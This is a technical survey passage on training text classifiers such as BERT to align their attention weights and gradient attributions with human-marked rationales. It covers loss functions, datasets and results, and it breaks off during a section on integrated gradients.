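# Supervising attention and attributions of text models with human rationales

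## Human rationales, attention and attributions in text classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful, offensive or normal for a social media post. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already labelled. In rationale supervision, annotators also mark the words that justify each label, and the training procedure adds a penalty when the classifier's explanation of its decision highlights different words. Once trained, the classifier receives only the text, without the marks.

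Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the idea of learning from phrases that annotators highlight, as a way around the credit assignment problem. A review of several hundred words has a single label, and any of the words could be responsible for it. A learning algorithm needs many reviews to separate the words that matter from those that don't, and a highlighted phrase hints at which ones do. Their classifier was linear, with one weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks, so highlighting a word gave fairly direct information about its weight. In a neural network, it is much harder to trace how a word affects the decision.

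### How a BERT-style classifier works

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the network that much of the research on rationale supervision still uses, in its original form or a close variant. BERT's tokens are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special classification token, usually written CLS, goes in front of every text. The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the smaller of the two original versions) by adding one vector for the token's identity, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence when the input is a pair.

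These vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. Self-attention is the part of the layer that moves information between positions, and BERT takes it from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The layer multiplies the current vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is then a weighted average of the values at all positions $j$:

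$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the same computation is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 over $j$ for each $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the dot products from growing so large that the training gradients nearly vanish.

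BERT runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each of its 12 layers, so a single text produces 144 tables of attention weights. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the input vector at each position. This addition, called a residual connection, lets each position keep part of its earlier content. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

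The classifier predicts the label from only the final-layer vector at CLS. A classification head multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax. For a two-way sentiment task, the head has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the network below it. Devlin and colleagues trained that network to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on labelled texts then adjusts all the weights in both the network and the head.

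Explanations based on BERT's attention usually use the weights from CLS to the other positions. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2024), for instance, takes them from the top layer and averages over the heads. Such a weight cannot simply be read as the importance of the word at that position, because by the top layer the vector there is a contextualised representation, meaning that it has absorbed information from other tokens. In a review containing "not good", the vector at "good" may already contain the negation and much of the rest of the review.

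Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how misleading attention weights can be as a guide to which tokens matter. They trained a six-layer network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the input tokens one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights from the CLS token was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers two to four (0.10, −0.11 and −0.09), and only 0.29 in the sixth.

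### Attributions

An attribution gives each input token a score meant to measure how much the token contributed to the prediction. Attention weights are one candidate for these scores. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for computing attributions, divides the methods into perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the effect on the output, and gradient methods, which use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Attention weights fit neither description because they come directly from the model's internal components.

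The gradient method that matters most here is input times gradient. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for a label and $x_i$ for the input vector of token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ lists how fast the score would rise if each number in $x_i$ rose slightly. The attribution is the dot product of the two:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

For example, with an input vector of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the token gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats the gradient alone as a measure of sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input turns it into an estimate of importance. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains why with a first-order approximation. Setting $x_i$ to zero would change the score by roughly $-\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, so $a_i$ estimates how much the score would drop without the token. Because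 the estimate extrapolates from the slope at a single point, it can fail completely. The same paper gives a tiny network whose two inputs affect the output even though both gradients are zero.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which tries to trace attention back to the input tokens. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the residual connection, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across successive layers. In the verb experiment, this raised the sixth-layer correlation with the blanking effects from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain did not carry over to a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where top-layer attention correlated with the input gradients at 0.09 and rollout at 0.13.

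*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a perturbation method that uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP scores a token by how much the expected prediction changes when the token is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the text's tokens one at a time. Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, so in practice programs approximate the average.

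All of these are estimates, and as the DistilBERT figures suggest, two reasonable methods can rank the same tokens quite differently.

### Human rationales and how researchers collect them

A human rationale is the set of tokens in a text that an annotator marks as justifying the text's label. Training code represents it as a sequence with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for every other token.

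The most direct way to get a human rationale is to ask annotators for highlights. Zaidan and colleagues asked them to mark words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see a film, such as "the romance was enchanting". Annotators did not have to look for every piece of evidence. One of the researchers marked 1,800 film reviews this way, with about 8.5 phrases in each. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) later defended marking text rather than the features of a particular classifier, because an annotator can highlight a phrase without knowing anything about the model, and other researchers can reuse the highlights with future models. The argument still applies to models such as BERT, which came ten years later.

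Highlights vary considerably from person to person. In a smaller comparison, four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review. Zaidan and colleagues counted any overlap between two phrases as a match, but the share of one annotator's phrases that another had also marked still ranged from 40% to 80%. Annotators used a few phrases to support opposite labels. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another used part of the same phrase to call it negative. Marking reasons as well as labels took three of the four annotators about twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth about four and a half times as long.

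*e-SNLI* (2018) provides highlighted words and written explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers first highlighted the essential words and then, as *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) describes, wrote a one-sentence explanation that had to reuse at least half of them. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis, and the highlighted words are "sits" and "laying". *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) also derives rationales from the written explanations, by marking every token in the premise and hypothesis whose word also occurs in the explanation, except stopwords such as "the" and "of".

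Part of what looks like human judgement about relevant words in e-SNLI comes from the annotation instructions. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales, lists the rules. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment, at least one in each sentence for contradiction, and words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs.

A third source of rationales is sentiment labels on phrases. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, released the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from the parse trees of film review sentences. The annotators didn't mark justifications, but Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, wrote a rule that turns the strongly positive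 or negative phrases into rationales. Ferreira and colleagues train on these rationales. It takes even less work to choose the tokens by rule from the start, for instance with a list of words that should or shouldn't matter. Such rationales reflect a person's opinion about words in general rather than a judgement about the particular text.

Carton and colleagues also measured how much text the rationales cover:

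| Dataset | Texts | Average length in words | Average share of words in the rationale | Meant to be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Zaidan and colleagues) | 2,000 | 774 | 11% | No |
| SST, with derived rationales | 9,620 | 19 | 35% | Yes |
| e-SNLI | 568,939 | 21 | 25% | Yes |

The last column matters for training because a penalty that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will be wrong about many words in the film reviews, where annotators could stop once they had marked enough. DeYoung and colleagues had to collect new, exhaustive markings on two of the ten parts of that dataset before they could use it to test whether a model finds all the evidence.

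The standard dataset for hate speech is *HateXplain* (2020), which has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labeled by three annotators as normal, offensive or hate speech. Posts in the normal class have no rationales, as *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes, because they contain nothing offensive or hateful to mark. Agreement between annotators is low. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so a model trained on this dataset learns a compromise between annotators who often disagreed. There were few alternatives until recently. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English.

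### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

An explanation can be good in two unrelated ways. It is plausible if it agrees with what people would mark or accept, and faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the model's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues stress that comparing a model's explanation with human rationales tests only plausibility. Faithfulness concerns reliance, the degree to which the prediction depends on given tokens and would change if they did. Reliance is the same whichever words an explanation highlights.

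If every negative review in the training data ended in a question mark, as in "I hate this movie?", and every positive one in an exclamation mark, a classifier could get every training label right from the last character alone. The punctuation would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, deliberately built similar training sets by swapping the punctuation in some of the film reviews.

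Suppose it does exactly that, and that its attention from CLS, leaving special tokens aside, is 0.70 on "hate", 0.10 on "movie", 0.08 on "I", 0.07 on "this" and 0.05 on the question mark. This explanation is plausible, since most readers would accept it at a glance. But it is unfaithful, because the prediction stays negative when "hate" is deleted and flips when the question mark is changed to an exclamation mark. The attention formula allows this because by the top layer the vector at "hate" may contain information about the question mark, which CLS can receive by attending to "hate".

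Plausibility is easy to measure once human rationales exist, but DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. Researchers usually measure it by deleting or masking tokens and checking how the prediction changes.

### Scoring the explanation and the classifier

A common measure of plausibility is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the explanation gives a randomly chosen token from the human rationale a higher score than a randomly chosen token from the rest of the text. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one about 0.5, though many papers multiply these values by 100.

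In the example above, the rationale is "hate", which outscores all four other tokens, so the attention map has a perfect AUC of 1. An attribution method that ranked the question mark first and "hate" second would describe this classifier more accurately but score only 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Ferreira and colleagues warn that it can overrate an explanation when the rationale is a small part of the text, so they also report two other ranking measures. They found that the top-layer attention of a sentiment classifier trained on SST without any rationales had an AUC of 35.6 out of 100, which is worse than chance. Input times gradient scored 50.7 on the same models.

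Many of these studies score the classifier's labels with macro F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers for that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's examples that the model labels correctly). Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, giving rare and common classes equal weight. One of the test sets that Ferreira and colleagues use, a sample of Amazon reviews, is 77.5% positive. A program that always answered "positive" would be right 77.5% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 on the positive class and 0 on the negative one, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

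Neither number can reveal a shortcut if the test data come from the same source as the training data, since the shortcut works there too. Researchers therefore also test models out of distribution, on data drawn from a different source or built differently. Ferreira and colleagues train on short SST snippets and test on full-length film reviews, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews of businesses. A good score suggests that the model has learned something about sentiment and not just the quirks of one collection. It is weaker evidence about which words the model relies on, because a training method can make a model perform better on new data without directing it to any particular word.

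Rationale supervision pushes a model's attention weights or attribution scores towards the human marks, in the hope that its decision will come to depend on the same words. In the question-mark example, the explanation already matched the marks perfectly but the decision did not depend on them, so a penalty on the attention map would have corrected almost nothing. Ferreira and colleagues call this mismatch between an attribution and the model's decision process a faithfulness gap, and point out that training on the explanation could widen it. A model that has learned to highlight the right words may still not use them to make its decision.

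## Losses that pull attention towards human rationales

Attention supervision adds one term to a classifier's ordinary training objective. For each text with a rationale, the training program runs the classifier, reads off some of its attention weights and compares them with a target made from the human marks. The size of the mismatch is the attention loss, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{att}}$$

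$L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy (the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the correct label). $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. Attention weights vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce both terms together. Papers differ in how they build the target, which attention weights they supervise and how they measure the mismatch.

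### Turning marks into a target

Attention weights sum to 1 and the 0s and 1s of a rationale usually don't, so most methods first convert the rationale into a distribution. Write $r_i$ for the mark on token $i$ and $d_i$ for its target weight. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, divide each mark by the number of marked tokens:

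$$d_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

If an annotator marks "truly superb" in "a truly superb film", the target attention weights are (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). When a sentence pair has both highlighted words and a written explanation, Stacey and colleagues average the targets from the two. When the highlights cover only the hypothesis, as in neutral pairs, Stacey and colleagues use the written explanation alone, so that the target can include words from the premise.

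Other papers use a softmax:

$$d_i = \frac{\exp(s\, r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, r_j)}$$

The plain version sets $s = 1$. An unmarked token contributes $\exp(0) = 1$, so it always keeps some weight, and the target for "a truly superb film" becomes (0.13, 0.37, 0.37, 0.13). In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, "I hate this movie" with only "hate" marked, the softmax puts 0.475 on "hate" and 0.175 on each of the other three words, which together get more than half of the weight.

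The leftover weight matters most in long texts. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues fed to BERT average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. For a review of that length, a plain softmax puts only 16% of the target on the rationale, compared with 7% if attention were even. A larger $s$ puts more of the target on the rationale. *Less is More* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) sets $s$ to 3 or 5, which would raise the rationale's share to 59% or 91% for the same review.

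Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) skip the conversion in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* and compare attention directly with the 0s and 1s. Attention that sums to 1 can't put a weight of 1 on both "truly" and "superb", so the loss never reaches zero, but under squared error the best attainable attention is still (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

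Texts without marks need separate treatment, because dividing by a sum of zero is undefined and a softmax over all zeros gives a uniform target. Eilertsen and colleagues switch off the attention loss for the normal posts in HateXplain.

### Measuring the mismatch

Let $a_i$ be the attention to token $i$, $n$ the number of tokens and $R$ the set of marked tokens. The table shows five losses for two attention maps over "a truly superb film", with the target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The first map mostly misses the rationale, and the second mostly covers it.

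| Loss | Formula | Attention (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | Attention (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed squared error | $\sum_i (a_i - d_i)^2$ | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert a_i - d_i \rvert$ | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i d_i \ln (d_i / a_i)$ | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i \in R} \left[\min\left(\frac{a_i}{\max_{j \notin R} a_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right]^2$ | 0.81 | 0 |
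| Attention mass outside the rationale | $\sum_{i \notin R} a_i$ | 0.70 | 0.20 |

For the first map, the squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.50. Many papers divide this sum by $n$ to get the mean squared error, here 0.125. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Tokens whose target is zero add nothing to it, which leaves 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 1.26. Some papers instead use the cross-entropy $-\sum_i d_i \ln a_i$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the target, so training is the same.

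The order loss only requires every marked token to get at least as much attention as the most attended unmarked one. It is zero for the second map, even though a fifth of the attention is still on "a" and "film". *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these losses and recommends the order loss for noisy rationales. Attention mass, which Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, ignores how the marked tokens share the attention. A map with all its attention on "truly" has an attention mass loss of 0, but its squared error is 0.50 and its KL divergence is infinite because "superb" gets no attention.

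Squared error and KL divergence also differ in how gradient descent changes the scores that go into the attention softmax. For KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the score of token $i$ is $a_i - d_i$. In the first map, that gives an upward push of 0.4 on "truly" and 0.3 on "superb", so the word further from its target gets the stronger push. The gradient of squared error has an extra factor of $a_i$, which changes the pushes to 0.11 on "truly" and 0.18 on "superb", so squared error hardly moves a marked word that starts with almost no attention.

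### Which attention weights to supervise

BERT produces 144 tables of attention weights, and anyone designing the loss has to choose which of them to supervise. Most papers supervise the row for the CLS token, but they agree less on which layers and heads to use. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that earlier studies had supervised every head in every layer, a fraction of the heads in each layer, or only the last layer. Stacey and colleagues chose the last layer because supervising earlier ones worked less well in their tests.

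They also supervised only three of that layer's 12 heads. Their attention loss compares each chosen head with the target separately and averages over the $H$ chosen heads:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_{h,i} - d_i)^2$$

To choose the heads, they first trained models with one supervised head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the supervision helped. They then supervised the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together, with five random seeds for each number. Supervising three heads worked best. Trying every combination of the 12 heads would have meant 4,095 conditions instead of 17. They acknowledge that this shortcut can miss the best set, because heads that do well alone may not do well together.

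Their explanation is that heads have different functions, and training them all towards one target makes them less varied. Supervising all 12 still beat the unsupervised model, but by less. The attention figures fit this explanation. Punctuation received 14.2% of the attention from CLS without supervision, 7.7% with three supervised heads and 0.9% with 12. Supervising three heads was still enough to change the layer below, which was not supervised directly. The premise's share of attention there rose from 31.1% to 54.8%, about the same as with all 12 heads supervised (54.2%).

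The choice may matter less for other tasks. On hate speech, Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the last six layers in turn and got macro F1 scores between 0.671 and 0.687, with no trend from lower to higher layers. Herrewijnen and colleagues usually average the last layer's heads and found no significant change when they used the top three instead.

Averaging the heads before computing the loss constrains them less than supervising each head separately. If one head puts all its attention on "truly" and another puts all of it on "superb", their average matches a target of 0.50 on each word. The loss is then zero, although each head alone would have a squared error of 0.50.

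Another option is to apply the attention loss to a new attention layer on top of BERT instead of to BERT's own attention. In the version that Stacey and colleagues tested, a small network computes a score between 0 and 1 from each token's final vector $h_i$. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the weights $a_i$ that the loss supervises, and the classifier takes the weighted average $\sum_i a_i h_i$ as input in place of the CLS vector. The extra layer improved accuracy over plain BERT only when trained with the attention loss, and the gain was smaller than when they supervised three existing heads.

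### Setting the weight of the loss

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the attention loss, which differs by orders of magnitude between loss functions. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the attention losses of BERT before any training on the task. On film reviews, the KL divergence was 0.084, the mean absolute error 0.00072 and the mean squared error 0.0000008. A two-way classifier that gives both labels equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so with $\lambda = 1$ the mean squared error would be about a millionth of the classification loss and would have almost no effect on training.

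Text length accounts for much of this. In a long text each attention weight is small, so the squared differences are tiny. Taking the mean shrinks the loss further by dividing their sum by several hundred tokens. On HateXplain posts, which average 27 tokens, the mean squared error started nearly 900 times higher than on film reviews. A value of $\lambda$ that works on one dataset can therefore be useless on the other.

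Herrewijnen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the attention loss by the ratio of the two starting losses, so that $\lambda = 1$ weights both terms equally at the start. Even so, the best $\lambda$ for BERT on film reviews with mean squared error fell from 61 with 100 training texts to 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with 1,472. With KL divergence, the best values were 7.6, 1.0, 0.28 and 11.2, with no obvious pattern. Each search had only 20 trials and also tuned the learning rate, so single values are probably noisy.

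Published values of $\lambda$ are hard to interpret without knowing how the loss is calculated. Stacey and colleagues settled on 1.0 for BERT after searching from 0.2 to 1.8, but they sum the squared errors over tokens rather than averaging them. Eilertsen and colleagues use 10 with a mean squared error against the raw marks. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 for every loss they compared. Some of the differences they found between losses may therefore come from how strongly each loss affected training.

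### From recurrent networks to moral rationales

Attention supervision began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Choi and colleagues used a network with one part that reads forwards and another that reads backwards, which together produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors and passes it to the classifier. Because the network has only one set of attention weights, researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to supervise.

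Choi and colleagues doubted that marking every training text was worth the effort. Listing the words that matter for the task takes much less work, because SST has about 208,000 word occurrences to consider but a vocabulary of only 16,000. But a listed word may be irrelevant in a particular text. In their example, "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", both "crowded" and "quick" are on the list, but only "crowded" supports the negative label.

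Their method, counterfactual attention supervision, uses the network itself to adapt the list to each text:

1. Train the network with targets made from the word list.
2. For each listed word in a text, set its attention weight to zero, rescale the other weights to sum to 1, and compute the prediction again.
3. If the class probabilities have moved by less than a threshold, halve the word's mark.
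4. Double $s$ in the softmax, rebuild the targets and train again, for up to five rounds.

Doubling $s$ keeps the targets from flattening out. A word whose mark was just halved keeps the same exponent $s\,r_i$, while the exponents of the other listed words double.

On SST, accuracy rose from 83.96% without attention supervision to 85.12% with the word list and 85.72% with the adapted targets. In distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, the accuracies were 86.04%, 87.19% and 89.13%, respectively. An ordinary BERT did better on both tasks, with 91.67% on SST and 93.25% on the hockey and baseball posts.

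The procedure partly reverses the idea of rationale supervision, because it changes the human marks to suit what the network already uses. The test in the second step is also imperfect, because setting the attention on "crowded" to zero doesn't remove the information about that word from the vectors at neighbouring words. When Choi and colleagues added a residual connection, which keeps each vector closer to its own word, their method's gain rose from 0.47 to 0.83 percentage points.

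HateXplain extended the method to BERT, training both a recurrent network and BERT with a cross-entropy loss on attention. It averages the annotators' marks before applying the softmax, so a word that two of three people marked gets an intermediate weight. Eilertsen and colleagues take a majority vote instead.

*X-MuTeST* (2026), like Choi and colleagues' method, moves from human targets to targets based on the model's behaviour. The first three epochs (passes through the training data) use human rationales. After that, the targets are the words that score highest on a measure of how single words, pairs and triples affect the output. As written, the paper's formula gives a phrase a high score when the model's output on the phrase alone differs from its output on the whole post, so a slur that is enough by itself to produce the prediction would get a low score. The total loss is $\alpha L_{\text{att}}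 + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{task}}$, with $\alpha$ at 0.3 in the first stage and 0.6 or 0.7 in the second, which corresponds to raising $\lambda$ from about 0.4 to between 1.5 and 2.3.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) changes what the annotators mark. It proposes Supervised Moral Rationale Attention, in which the rationales are the words that express a moral judgement. These follow Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Vargas and colleagues reason that slurs vary between languages and cultures, while the moral violations behind hate speech are more stable. Two experts annotated 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments, half of them offensive. Training penalises the mean squared error between the last layer's attention from CLS and the first annotator's marks,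 with a weight of 0.001, and leaves out comments without moral content.

The gains in classification were small. With BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, macro F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.911 for hate speech and from 0.757 to 0.772 for moral categories. With a multilingual BERT, the score for moral categories fell from 0.197 to 0.170. It is hard to be confident that the moral rationales produced the improvement, because Vargas and colleagues give no spread across training runs and the attention term never added more than 0.001 to the loss, since a mean squared error between numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. On the hate speech task, agreement between BERTimbau's explanations and the marks rose from a token-level F1 of 0.846 to 0.896. But removing the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by 0.153, less than the 0.173 for the model without supervision.

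*Less Is Moral* (2026) also uses moral rationales, with a variant of the added attention layer. A separate selector first learns to predict which tokens a person would mark. The classifier then averages the token vectors, using weights that mix the encoder's attention with the selector's predictions in a learned proportion. At test time, the predicted rationale therefore helps determine the vector used for classification.

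### Larger models and decoders

Most of this work trains models that are small by current standards. Stacey and colleagues trained BERT, with 110 million parameters, and DeBERTa, with 409 million. Eilertsen and colleagues, Vargas and colleagues, Herrewijnen and colleagues and *X-MuTeST* all train BERT or similar encoders with well under a billion parameters. Some of these papers use larger models for other purposes. *X-MuTeST* uses Llama 3.1 to select words to add to its final explanations, and Vargas and colleagues prompt GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for comparison.

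Attention losses exist for larger decoders, which generate text one token at a time. A decoder has no CLS token, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The target therefore has to specify which earlier tokens matter for each generated token.

In *CAT*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained decoders with 1.1, 1.5 and 8 billion parameters this way. People wrote a few examples of which words determine which others, and an assistant language model then annotated the training data. The attention loss averages attention weights over all layers and heads. It penalises a position when the ratio of mean attention on relevant tokens to mean attention on the rest falls below a chosen threshold. The weight of the loss shrinks with each epoch.

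In one of their synthetic tasks, the model predicts cancer risk from a list of attributes. In the training data, an irrelevant attribute such as clothing size and a relevant one such as body weight rise and fall together, but in the test data they no longer do. The attention loss raised the 8-billion-parameter model's test accuracy from 64.5% to 90.5%. On five ordinary arithmetic and reasoning benchmarks, the average gain was 1.56 points.

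*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trains the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to match the attention of a teacher model. Supervising only the last layer gave an average score of 34.02, against 32.54 for the last two layers and 31.04 for the last three, which agrees with what Stacey and colleagues found for BERT. The targets here come from the teacher model, and those in *CAT* come mostly from an assistant model. No one appears to have trained a decoder of this size on rationales that people marked text by text.

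## Losses that penalise gradients and other attributions

An attribution penalty acts on scores calculated from the model's output, such as its gradient with respect to each token, whereas an attention loss acts only on weights inside the network. The training objective is still the classification loss plus a weighted penalty. The training program has to recompute the scores for every annotated text as the model changes, so the attribution method must be differentiable and use little time and memory, as Ferreira and colleagues note.

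### Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed marking the features that should not affect the answer. Training then shrinks the gradient of the output with respect to the marked features:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

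Here $n$ runs over training examples, $k$ over classes and $d$ over input features. The first term is the cross-entropy, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large network weights $\theta_i$. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Human rationales use the opposite convention, where 1 marks a relevant token.

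The middle term uses log probabilities, which worked best in practice. One advantage is that they keep the penalty strong when the model is confident. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of one class and $s$ the difference between the two class scores. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\nabla s$, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is $(1-2p)\nabla s$. At $p = 0.99$ the two factors are 0.0099 and −0.98, so a penalty on the plain probability would barely penalise a confident prediction based on a marked feature.

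Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead. They decided against it because no one knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the obvious target for an irrelevant feature is zero. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary.

They tested the penalty on data in which they had planted misleading features, so they could mark these features without annotators. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit, while the shades in the test images were random. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty on the squares, its test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. The paper's only text data, newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity,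 had no marked features.

If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy can favour a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about equal in size. They also point out that the penalty can help without any human knowledge. Setting $A$ to 1 everywhere trains the model to be less sensitive to every feature, which Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 can improve generalisation.

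### Why training needs second derivatives

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each network weight. The gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate a second time. Take a network with one input and two weights, $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$. Its input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = vw\left(1-\tanh^2(wx)\right)$$

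To reduce the square of this quantity, the training program has to know how it changes with $w$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial x} = v\left(1-\tanh^2(wx)\right)\left(1-2wx\tanh(wx)\right)$$

In a large network, penalising the input gradient takes a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second backward pass through both. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretations are Useful* that this can more than double the memory needed, because the program has to store gradients as well as activations for every layer.

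### Pushing away from words or pulling towards them

For text, the marks and the penalty have to apply to whole tokens, because an annotator can't say which of the 768 numbers in a token's BERT vector are irrelevant. Text methods therefore combine the gradients for each token's vector into one score.

Some losses push attributions away from words known to mislead, while others pull them towards words known to matter. Papers often treat both as ways of teaching a model to use the right words. Joshi and colleagues, for example, describe a single kind of word-list rationale in which the words may be either important or unimportant.

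Pushing attributions away from misleading words takes much less annotation than pulling them towards the right ones. Someone who knows that "Muslim" or "gay" misleads a hate speech classifier can list the word once, and the penalty applies in every text that contains it. They need only claim that the listed words should not drive the prediction, without saying which other words should.

Pulling attributions towards relevant words requires knowing which words in each text justify its label. Relevance usually depends on context, so the most direct source is an annotator who reads and marks every text. A loss that compares every token with a 0 or a 1 also treats the unmarked words as irrelevant, because it pushes attributions away from them. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) argue in *Saliency Learning* that it is often unrealistic to call any word in a text completely irrelevant, even a stopword.

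A gradient penalty can target some words independently of the rest more easily than an attention loss can. Attention weights sum to 1, so any weight that a marked word gains must come from other tokens. Gradients have no fixed total, so a penalty can act on the gradients of a few words without specifying what the others should be.

### Penalties on misleading words

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, worked on a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They penalised integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

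$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

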